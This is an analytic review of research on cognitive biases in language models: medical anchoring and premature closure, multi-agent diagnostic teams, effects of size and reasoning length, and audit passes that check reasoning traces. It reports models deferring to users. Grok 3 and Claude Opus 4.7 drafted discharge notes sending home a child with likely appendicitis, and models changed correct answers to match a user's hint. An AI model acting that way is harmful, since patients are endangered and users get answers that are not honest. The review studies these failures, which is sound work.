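Leaving out pairs with a wrong control diagnosis should exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, but it doesn't exclude all of them. Chen and colleagues started from cases in which two diseases were almost equally probable, and GPT-5 misdiagnosed nearly half of the controls. Some of its correct control diagnoses may have been lucky guesses. A model that couldn't distinguish the two diseases and guessed between them at random would have a trap rate of 50%, about the same as GPT-5's.

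The case checks offer some evidence that the models had the knowledge. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, confirmed that the trap case pointed to its new diagnosis. When the same models had to name the diagnosis themselves, each succeeded in fewer than a third of the pairs whose control case it had diagnosed correctly. Apparently they could often recognise a diagnosis that they failed to make. However, confirming a proposed diagnosis is easier than making one, and a model inclined to agree might confirm a wrong one. Doctors also reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid, so faulty cases are unlikely to explain much of the trap rate.

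Chen and colleagues then gave Qwen3-32B access to medical literature and similar solved cases, and made it check the evidence for and against each disease. Its accuracy on control cases rose from 40.3% to 69.5%, and the share of traps that worked fell from 43.5% to 33.8%. The improvement may have come from the extra knowledge, the checking, or both.

### Answering when no option is correct

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for premature closure between November 2025 and April 2026. They removed the correct option from half of a set of 500 MedQA questions. Although the prompt allowed the models to decline to answer, the models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time when no option was correct. Results were similar on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools.

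The researchers also used a set of requests that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers, and HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. The table shows how often each model inappropriately committed to an answer or action. The safety prompt told the models to decline unless they were highly confident that one option was correct.

| Model | MedQA, no correct option | Same, with safety prompt | Health conversations | Provocative requests |
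|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 91% |

The safety prompt lowered most models' accuracy on the unaltered questions by only about one point. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the unaltered ones, because it also declined to answer questions it could have got right.

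These tests measure different things. In the altered MedQA questions, the patient description is complete, but the correct option is missing. A model may work out the correct diagnosis, fail to find it in the list and choose the nearest match, since exam questions nearly always have an answer. Such a model has failed to notice a faulty question, which is different from a doctor failing to gather enough information about a patient.

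Some of the HealthBench conversations come closer to premature closure in the clinical sense. In 181 low-risk questions, doctors had judged that the user gave too little context, and the models answered without asking for more in 73.2% (GPT-5.4) to 96.1% (DeepSeek R1) of cases. Another 180 questions were also vague but possibly urgent, and the models failed to advise urgent care in 5.0% to 35.8% of cases. The models seem to respond to signs of danger much better than to missing information. But the standard prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which encouraged them to answer at once. GPT-5.4 was also the main judge of the responses, including its own, although its judgements largely agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.7.

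The provocative requests mostly test whether a model defers to the user. One describes a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asks for discharge notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, in some cases while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. In those cases, the model followed an unsafe instruction rather than settling on a diagnosis too early.

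### The condition that comes first

In a real consultation, information arrives gradually and a patient may have more than one illness. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients with one to four conditions. The model could ask up to 20 questions before listing all its diagnoses, and the prompt included a warning not to stop at one. The simulated patients described symptoms but did not propose diagnoses, so deference to the patient is unlikely to explain the model's errors.

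To test for anchoring, the researchers created patients with two equally severe conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening with the findings of a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other one. Because each condition came first in one of the two runs, the gap can't come from the model being better at diagnosing one of them.

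The model's tendency to miss the second condition could still come partly from unequal evidence, because the opening gives it findings for the first condition but it has to ask questions to discover the second. In another experiment, Kesmen and colleagues kept the patient the same but varied two of the opening symptoms. GPT-5.6 found the second condition 51% of the time when both conditions could cause those symptoms, compared with 37% when only the first could. Its success with the first condition barely changed. The shared symptoms helped, but the model still named both conditions in only 32% of those consultations, up from 27%.

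Giving GPT-5.6 all the findings at once did not solve the problem. In the main benchmark, it named exactly the right pair of conditions for 10% of patients with two conditions when it had the full record, and for 6% when it had to ask questions. These figures are for DDXPlus, one of two sources of patient data and also the source of the MedEinst cases. A simple statistical classifier recovered between 79% and 99% of the exact sets from the same records, so the records contained the necessary information. But an exact match is a strict standard. Even for patients with one condition, GPT-5.6 met it only 30% of the time with the full record, and models often failed by adding wrong diagnoses to the right one.

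Longer questioning had a similar effect. When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 continue for 20 questions, its list for two-condition patients contained an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. So stopping too early was not the main reason it missed the second condition. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a related failure in step-by-step triage, where models stick to the complaint that brought the patient in.

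Early diagnoses can also persist as test results arrive. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request each piece of information. By the last round, they requested only about a quarter of what was available. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct at the end, which the researchers describe as pronounced anchoring.

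For comparison, of the 307 diagnoses that were fully correct in the first round, 156 (50.8%) were no longer so in the last. Starting with an imperfect diagnosis therefore raised the chance of ending with one by only about 15 points, and part of that difference must be due to some cases being harder throughout. The standard for full credit also rose, from a broad diagnosis at first to one that specified the genetic subtype later. Many models kept the correct disease but didn't add the subtype. Braitsch and colleagues count this as anchoring on an early level of precision, but a model that didn't know the classification system would do the same.

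They also looked for bias in 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 of the models. Claude Opus 4.6, rather than clinicians, labeled the traces, and one of the researchers checked a random sample of 50. Claude flagged 89 traces (8.8%), most often for premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. Across all 32 models, more than half of the diagnoses were not fully correct in both the first and last rounds. Either most of the mistakes left no visible sign in the traces, or Claude missed many of the signs. At a rate of 8.8%, a sample of 50 would contain only four or five flagged traces, too few to tell which explanation is right.

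Labels of this kind also depend on the categories available. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) used a language model to classify 738 diagnostic failures. It attributed 348 to poor initial hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate investigations. The researchers concluded that faulty reasoning was a bigger problem than missing knowledge. But some of the poor hypotheses may have reflected gaps in knowledge, since a model can't propose a disease it has no information about.

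### Why two studies of medical agent teams disagree

Some systems divide a diagnosis among several copies of a model, called agents, which play the doctor, the patient and a specialist. Two studies added biases to such teams and got very different results. *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (Hassan, Liu and colleagues) reported accuracy losses of up to 32 points. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found losses of no more than 6 points, and anchoring did not change accuracy from its 50% baseline.

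The model can't explain the difference, since both teams used GPT-4.1 at the same low temperature. Both also drew on the same collection of 214 MedQA cases. Nine biases appear in both studies:

| Bias | Hassan and colleagues (baseline 80%) | Liu and colleagues (baseline 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 76% | 50% |
| Availability | 72% | 46% |
| Confirmation | 68% | 48% |
| Overconfidence | 56% | 44% |
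| Premature closure | 48% | 48% |
| Representativeness | 64% | 52% |
| Omission | 76% | 50% |
| Status quo | 68% | 46% |
| Sunk cost | 68% | 46% |

The two studies report similar results for anchoring. Hassan and colleagues ran 25 MedQA cases for each bias, so the fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% is a difference of one case. The results differ more for the other biases. The average drop in accuracy across all nine biases was 13.8 points in the first study and 2.2 in the second.

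The most likely explanation is that Hassan and colleagues wrote the bias into the doctor agent's instructions, where it applied to the whole consultation. Their example for recency bias mentions a recent cancer diagnosis in a similar patient and adds, "This affects how you interact with the patient." A model that follows this instruction is acting out a bias on request. The resulting losses show how a biased doctor agent would affect a team, but not how easily GPT-4.1 becomes biased.

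Liu and colleagues inserted a single biased suggestion into the conversation and left the doctor agent's instructions unchanged. The suggestion pointed to the wrong area of medicine, without necessarily naming a disease. They placed it where the agent's working diagnosis had changed most sharply in an earlier run, because they expected the agent to be easiest to sway there. The agent could still recover in the rest of the conversation, including any discussion with the specialist.

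The choice of cases probably mattered as well, because a misleading suggestion can't lower accuracy on a case that the team of agents would have got wrong anyway. Liu and colleagues needed cases in which the doctor agent's judgment had shifted sharply, and these were harder than average. The agents got 50% of them right without interference, compared with 58% across all 214 cases.

Chance can also affect the results greatly with so few cases. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, a wrong suggestion with no particular bias lowered accuracy from 50% to 48%. In a separate set of 25 cases, the same kind of suggestion during the patient interview lowered it from 60% to 32%. A single suggestion can evidently lower accuracy greatly in some cases, so the small losses in the table do not prove that agent teams resist bias. In the study by Hassan and colleagues, the 32-point loss for premature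 closure is eight cases out of 25. It was the largest result among 22 biases, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Testing both methods on the same, much larger set of cases would show how much of the disagreement comes from the instructions.

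## Whether larger models and longer reasoning reduce bias

Larger models usually make fewer biased errors on questions with a correct answer, but size helps less when a question asks for a preference. In an experiment from October 2026, models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than models that did not, but other studies have found that reasoning helps on some tasks.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Reasoning length is the number of tokens the model writes before answering, which can vary between questions. Developers often change both at once, along with the training data, so if a new model is less biased, readers can't tell from that alone which change helped.

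*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on puzzles of the bat-and-ball type and on questions with a false assumption that readers tend to miss. GPT-3 made human-like intuitive errors, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. This suggested that progress might remove these biases, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also had different training from GPT-3, and puzzles this famous are likely to be in the training data.

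### Beliefs and preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues found that progress in models had opposite effects on their answers to two kinds of question. They put 16 questions from research on people to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Ten were about beliefs, such as estimates and probabilities, and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk.

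One preference question has two versions. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a certain gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the certain option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people nevertheless take the certain gain in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same every time, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain option.

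The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human error) or neither. They then compared four large models with their predecessors, and with smaller models of the same generation. The table shows the differences in percentage points, after allowing for differences between model families:

| Comparison | Preferences, rational | Preferences, human-like | Beliefs, rational | Beliefs, human-like |
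|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | −23.1 | +27.3 | +40.9 | −33.3 |
| Larger models against smaller ones | −33.1 | +21.6 | +23.9 | −15.7 |

All of these differences are statistically reliable except the 21.6-point rise in human-like preferences with size. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve beliefs, but they did not test either explanation.

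A human-like preference is not necessarily a mistake. All four large models preferred gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds. That preference violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, but many sensible people share it, so it is less clearly an error than an incorrect probability.

Models also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. On the one anchoring question, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the rational answer, while Claude 3 Opus gave the human-like answer 57% of the time and Llama 3 70B always did. On the base-rate question, Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer, and the other three always did. A hundred answers to a single question are not enough to show how a model handles that bias in general.

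The size comparison also has weaknesses. Most of the parameter counts are unofficial estimates, and the study treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 even though GPT-4o scored higher on a standard knowledge test. The Llama pair best isolates the effect of size, because Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B have similar designs and training data.

Since the 16 questions came from published research, the larger models may have memorized more of the answers. A forecasting task avoids this problem by using randomly generated series. Each value keeps a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average, plus noise. If the share is 20% and the last value was 50 above average, the best forecast is 10 above average. People typically overestimate how much of the distance will persist. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same error, while their larger counterparts were close to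 correct. But the larger models also made this error when they forecast five steps ahead instead of one.

The results of a second task, in which models decided how much to invest based on charts of share prices, are harder to interpret. People put more money into shares whose most eye-catching daily movements were gains. Bini and colleagues report that larger models behaved more like people, but this was mostly because a negative effect in the smaller models was closer to zero in the larger ones. For GPT, one measure of the effect was −0.0315 in the smaller model and −0.0055 in the larger one. The larger model was closer to the human pattern but also less affected by the look of the chart.

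### Size within one model family

Comparing several sizes of the same model shows the effect of size more clearly. Knipper and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and the table gives the share of biased answers for each. The average covers all eight biases in their study.

| Parameters | Average | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.3% | 43.7% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
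| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 44.1% | 86.8% | 52.8% |
| 3 billion | 40.5% | 43.8% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 42.0% | 64.2% | 53.0% |
| 14 billion | 33.7% | 29.7% | 63.5% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 30.6% | 27.7% | 39.8% | 59.9% |
| 72 billion | 30.6% | 23.9% | 44.2% | 59.5% |

The average stopped improving at 32 billion parameters, consistent with Knipper and colleagues' general conclusion that gains diminish beyond that size. But anchoring kept falling, and representativeness never improved much. The average also did not level off in every model family. In Llama 3.1, it fell from 38.7% at 8 billion parameters to 26.5% at 70 billion.

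The study's headline figure for models above 32 billion parameters is unclear. The abstract says that larger size can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion says "by up to 39.5%". The number equals the gap in percentage points between the most biased model, Qwen2.5-0.5B at 57.3%, and the least biased, o4-mini at 17.8%. If the figure was calculated from that gap, it is weak evidence about the effect of size, because o4-mini is a reasoning model and OpenAI has not published its parameter count.

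Size can also reduce one bias while increasing another. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) tested models that process both images and text. As they grew, most became less susceptible to appeals to authority but more inclined to agree with the user.

A smaller model may be less biased than a larger one. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning about rules with exceptions, and counts a model as anchored if it keeps its first prediction after new information changes the correct answer. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 did this in 43.3% of conversations and GPT-5-mini in 2.0%. On another type, GPT-5.1's rate was 5.1%, so its high rate depended on the type of problem.

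### An experiment on reasoning length

We can learn little about reasoning length from the studies of model size. In Bini and colleagues' standard prompt, for example, the model had to state its choice first and then explain it in fewer than 50 words.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Obada Kraishan, varied reasoning length directly. The idea behind the experiment came from the theory of fast and slow thinking. If a reasoning trace works like human deliberation, longer traces should mean less bias. Kraishan took 30 business scenarios from the Malberg benchmark, five for each of six biases, and set up four comparisons:

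- Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking
- GPT-5.1 with and without thinking
- DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering
- Qwen3-thinking against Qwen3-Instruct, which does not either

The first two comparisons use the same underlying model, so they isolate the effect of reasoning. In the other two, the models also differ in training.

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, then recorded how many tokens the models actually used. The averages differed greatly from the limits:

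| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limits but never reached the larger ones. The service that carried the requests converted all three of GPT-5.1's limits to the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-thinking did not follow the limits, and their reasoning could not be turned off, so Kraishan excluded their answers at a limit of 0, which were 1,300 of the 12,350 calls. Kraishan also analysed the measured tokens instead of the requested ones, because the requested limits would have counted GPT-5.1's three identical settings as different amounts of reasoning.

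Reasoning models were not reliably less biased than the models they were paired with. The average size of their shift was 0.031 higher (p = .157), about a third of one option on an 11-option scale, and it was slightly higher in all four families. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so reasoning is unlikely to reduce bias much in these scenarios. However, a model whose answers vary more after reasoning would also score higher without being more biased.

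Longer reasoning by the same model did not reliably reduce bias either. Claude provides the best test because its average reasoning length ranged from 0 to 620 tokens. The size of its shift rose by 0.0029 with each doubling of reasoning length, or about 0.03 over the whole range, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-5.1 became slightly more biased when it reasoned, but it used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, so its results only compare some reasoning with none.

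The six biases behaved very differently. A positive score means a shift in the human direction, and the p-values allow for the number of tests:

| Bias | Average score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 |

Every model showed anchoring in the same direction as humans, from 0.11 in Qwen3-thinking to 0.20 in Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. Framing effects were reliably in the opposite direction to humans'. Loss aversion had the largest average effect, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the average could be due to chance. The earlier doubt about how Kraishan assigned directions applies to this table, but the comparisons of size do not depend on those directions.

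Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected them, so that they now err in the opposite direction from people. If so, checking only for human-like framing effects would miss the problem. The experiment can't test this explanation because it measured only the models' answers.

The study has other substantial limits. It tested only five scenarios per bias, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any scenario. None of the seven models was among the strongest available by October 2026, and a current model might use a much longer reasoning trace differently.

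### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering the anchoring questions. Anchoring fell on all five scenarios by an average of 0.015, about 9% of the original effect and less than a sixth of one option on an 11-option scale. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057), and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

The instruction to list every number is easy enough to add that it is worth testing further, but it is unclear why it would help. In SynAnchors, Huang and colleagues found that the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on questions where the model was not anchored, so mentioning a number does not by itself protect a model from it. A model may mention an anchor because it is already relying on it, whereas a model told to list every number would mention the anchor as one figure among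 several.

### Studies that found less bias with reasoning

Several results suggest that larger models or longer reasoning can reduce bias. On SynAnchors, the two reasoning models were anchored on slightly fewer questions than GPT-4o, but they differ from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning.

The price negotiations run by Takenami and colleagues allow a closer comparison. A seller opened with an inflated price, and the researchers measured how much worse the buyer did than in ordinary negotiations. They scored the buyer 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the maximum it should accept. The table shows how far the score fell:

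| Buyer | Not told of the tactic | Told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a model built from Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions. But o1 did better than GPT-4o only after the prompt revealed the seller's plan. In one apartment negotiation, the seller asked both models for $2,850. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, and o1 held out for $1,950.

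Both reasoning models may have this advantage because they bargain more persistently, rather than because they resist anchoring, since they also got better prices when the seller wasn't instructed to use an anchor. A warning about the tactic also gives the buyer useful information, and a reasoning model may be better at using it to plan.

Knipper and colleagues concluded that reasoning reduced only framing bias, but their scores suggest a wider effect in some models. QwQ-32B gave fewer biased answers than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, and the average rate fell from 30.6% to 20.0%. Framing fell from 39.8% to 18.2% and representativeness from 59.9% to 41.3%, but anchoring fell only from 27.7% to 22.4%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output showed no such gain, giving biased answers 26.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B.

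These comparisons show the effect of a whole training programme. QwQ writes more before it answers than Qwen2.5 does, but it also has different parameters, so its advantage might remain even if it answered immediately. Kraishan's tests of Claude and GPT-5.1 avoid this problem because they compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

### GPT-5.2 on medical exam questions

In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2's quick Instant mode and slower Thinking mode on 193 questions from a British exam for physicians. They asked each question three times in each mode between December 2025 and February 2026.

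Instant answered correctly 94.8% of the time and Thinking 97.2%. In the main test, a model passed a question if at least two of its three answers were right. Thinking passed six questions that Instant failed, and the reverse happened once, a difference that could be chance (p = .125). In an analysis of every individual answer, however, Thinking's odds of being correct were 1.92 times Instant's (p = .014).

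Two reviewers who did not know which mode had produced each answer then assigned every error to one category:

| Type of error | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 7 | 4 |
| Unnecessary diagnosis, test or treatment | 4 | 2 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 2 |
| Overlooking a key detail | 3 | 0 |
| Premature closure | 3 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 1 |
| Settling for the first acceptable option | 0 | 1 |
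| Misreading the question | 9 | 3 |
| Faulty chain of reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 16 |

Errors in the first seven rows, which the researchers treat as cognitive biases, fell from 20 with Instant to 10 with Thinking. But their share of all errors barely changed, from 67% to 63%, so reasoning seems to have reduced mistakes in general rather than bias in particular. The individual categories are too small to compare. For instance, all three cases of premature closure came from repeated answers to one question.

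GPT-5.2 Thinking mainly improved on GPT-5.2 Instant by answering correctly more consistently. Instant made at least one error on 12 questions and Thinking on 11, but Instant repeated its errors more often. Longer reasoning also caused some mistakes. On a question about how a drug disturbs the body's salts, Thinking identified the correct mechanism, rejected it as "too trivial" and chose another. It answered that question correctly one time out of three, compared with two out of three for Instant.

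These labels also provide a different kind of evidence from Kraishan's scores. The exam questions contained no deliberately misleading detail, and the reviewers inferred each bias from the model's explanation. Accuracy was already near 95%, which left little room for reasoning to help.

### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer or check it. An exam question has a correct option, and the facts in the case can rule out the others. Similarly, on probability problems, Jhang's models made much smaller errors when the prompt asked for arithmetic steps. But Kraishan's marketing manager has no formula for the right budget, so a longer trace can add arguments for a figure near the anchor without exposing any mistake. The split between beliefs and preferences in the NBER study by Bini and colleagues suggests that size may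 work similarly.

Bias probably also depends on whether the model can recognise the misleading detail. For o1, a warning about the seller's tactic made the difference. Kraishan's anchoring prompts did not identify the number as arbitrary, so a model that reasoned carefully might still have treated it as a hint.

Reasoning can also make a model less likely to change its answer, which looks like resistance to bias when that answer is right. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when a clinician disagreed, but it also became much less likely to abandon a wrong one. On some tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives examples, although they were designed to have that effect.

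No study has yet varied these conditions together. A direct test would use the same anchors for questions with and without a calculable answer, state in half the prompts that the anchor is random, and switch reasoning on and off in a single model while counting the tokens it uses.

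## How an audit pass looks for bias in a reasoning trace

Neither a larger model nor a longer trace reliably removes bias, so developers can add an audit pass, in which a model checks a finished reasoning trace for errors. Audit passes have corrected errors caused by misleading hints, but they have also led models to abandon correct answers, and they often miss what the reasoning leaves out.

### The steps of an audit pass

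The auditor is the model that carries out the audit pass, and the audited model is the one whose reasoning it inspects. Suppose an audited model reads about a 55-year-old with sudden chest pain who blames a spicy meal, and answers "acid reflux". An audit pass could then go as follows:

1. The auditor receives the question, the answer and usually the reasoning trace. It does not receive the correct answer, because in real use nobody has it yet.
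2. It answers a set of questions, such as whether the findings support each claim and whether the reasoning considered a heart attack.
3. It gives a verdict. This may be a score or a simple flag, often with the name of the suspected bias and a short explanation.
4. The system acts on the verdict.

Systems differ most in the last step. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) sends a flagged answer back to the audited model with criticism and asks for a revision. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), the auditor reads the trace and writes the final judgement itself. Other systems only record the flag for a person to review.

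Audits also differ in what the auditor sees. *TRUST* (2025) describes a system that splits a trace into small segments and hides which model wrote them, so that auditors can't favour their own model family. In a test on 200 questions, single auditors' accuracy in judging traces ranged from 15.2% to 60.9%. The full system, which combines human, model and automated auditors, reached 34.1%. It removed the favouritism that single auditors showed, but was far less accurate than the best of them.

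### How many flags are right?

Two figures describe an auditor's performance. The detection rate is the share of biased answers that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are biased, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 40 | 10 | 50 |
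| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are right. The same arithmetic applies to screening tests, and anyone who treats a flag as 80% likely to be right is neglecting the base rate. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were biased, the same auditor would produce 240 correct flags and 70 false ones, so 77% would be right. An auditor tested on a collection full of biased answers will therefore look much better than it does in ordinary use.

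When bias is rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the flags more than catching every biased answer does. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 2% would make 68% of the flags correct, compared with 34% if the detection rate rose to 100%.

Even the original auditor could save a human reviewer a lot of work. By checking only the 135 flagged answers instead of all 1,000, the reviewer would see 40 of the 50 biased ones. Letting a model revise every flagged answer automatically is riskier, because most of those answers were sound.

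### Three audit designs

| Design | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether the reasoning shows a named bias, such as anchoring | It may suggest biases that are not there and miss any that are not on the list. |
| Blind audit | Whether the steps support the conclusion | It has little to object to in a consistent argument for a wrong answer. |
| Re-run without the cue | Whether the answer changes when a suspected cue is gone | Someone has to guess the cue. |

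*Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built around named biases. GPT-4 Turbo played the members of a small medical team. One agent made a diagnosis, another challenged it to counter anchoring and confirmation bias, and a senior doctor guided the discussion to prevent premature closure. The researchers ran 16 cases five times each. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, and after the discussion the leading diagnosis was right in 57.

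The result is less impressive than it looks because Ke and colleagues chose only cases that doctors had originally misdiagnosed, and they prompted the first agent to tend toward quick assumptions. Without correct first diagnoses, the study can't show a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the criticism would reject a correct diagnosis. Criticism that always rejected the first diagnosis would not have been penalized.

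In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues had models look for bias in prompts, which is easier than finding it in reasoning traces because the cue is in plain view. The best detector was QwQ, which could look up articles on cognitive biases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that are correct, was 1.00 for prompts claiming that everyone else had given a certain answer and 0.91 for prompts citing a recent news article. It was only 0.12 for prompts in which the user suggested an answer, which QwQ often labelled unbiased. Each bias had a single fixed wording, so QwQ may have scored highly only by recognising a phrase.

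QwQ then wrote a warning about the bias, and the researchers added it after each biased prompt. Average accuracy rose in all five models they tested. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.2 scored higher than they had on the original unbiased prompts, so the warnings may have improved their reasoning in general. But the researchers did not add warnings to unbiased prompts, so this study can't show how much harm a false alarm does either.

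An auditor told to look for anchoring might see it in any trace that mentions a number. A blind audit avoids planting such ideas. The auditor doesn't have the correct answer and judges only whether the steps support the conclusion. This works best when the reasoning in the trace doesn't match the model's answer.

Re-running the case without the suspected cue applies the paired test from bias research to a single answer. In the chest pain example, a developer would delete the remark about the spicy meal, run the case again in a new conversation and compare the diagnoses. This measures the cue's effect directly, whether or not the trace mentions it. One run of each version is not enough, and even ten may be too few. If the model diagnosed reflux in 8 of 10 runs with the remark and 3 of 10 without it, the difference could still be chance (p = .07).

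A spicy meal is also weak evidence of reflux, so a small change in the diagnosis would be reasonable. If the model ignored something it should have used, the developer has no cue to delete and would have to change the neglected fact instead, as the slope test does with the base rate.

### RAudit's four scores

Edward Chang and Longling Geng of Stanford University designed RAudit as a blind audit. The auditor, GPT-4o by default, gives each trace four scores:

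| Score | Question | Error it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | Does the conclusion follow from the steps? | Gaps and circular arguments |
| Evidential support | Does the evidence back each claim? | Unsupported claims |
| Alternatives | Did the reasoning explore and address competing explanations? | Certainty reached too early |
| Causal alignment | Is the evidence of the right kind for a causal question? | Treating a correlation as proof of a cause |

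The score for alternatives comes close to a test for premature closure. None of the four directly concerns anchors or base rates.

In the version for single models, the system combines the scores and accepts the answer if the combined score is at least 0.8 and the auditor finds no other problem. Otherwise the audited model receives specific criticism and tries again, for up to five rounds. If the reasoning still falls short, the system declines to answer and states what evidence is missing. The process took fewer than two rounds on average. Each score is supposed to run from 0 to 1, but the published averages lie between 3.76 and 4.77, so the auditor probably used a different scale in the experiments.

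Chang and Geng also prove that the correction signal stays within limits and that the process ends quickly if disagreement between agents keeps shrinking. Neither proof shows that the final answer is correct.

### Arithmetic with a misleading hint

The first experiment used 500 school-level word problems for each model. The prompt included a wrong answer as a confident hint from the user. The table shows accuracy without the hint, with it, and after an audit in a firm tone:

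| Model | No hint | Wrong hint | After audit | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.8% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 2.6 |

In one example, Llama correctly added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 to agree with the user's hint. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and Llama changed its answer to 45. The auditor did not need to know the right answer, because the trace already contained it.

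These gains have three possible explanations. The auditor may have found real contradictions. A second attempt may have helped regardless of the criticism, and Chang and Geng can't rule this out because they never tested a plain request to try again. Or the instructions may have pointed the model to the source of its error. In the Llama example, the auditor's instruction to check the answer "without prioritizing external hints" warned the model about the cue that caused the error.

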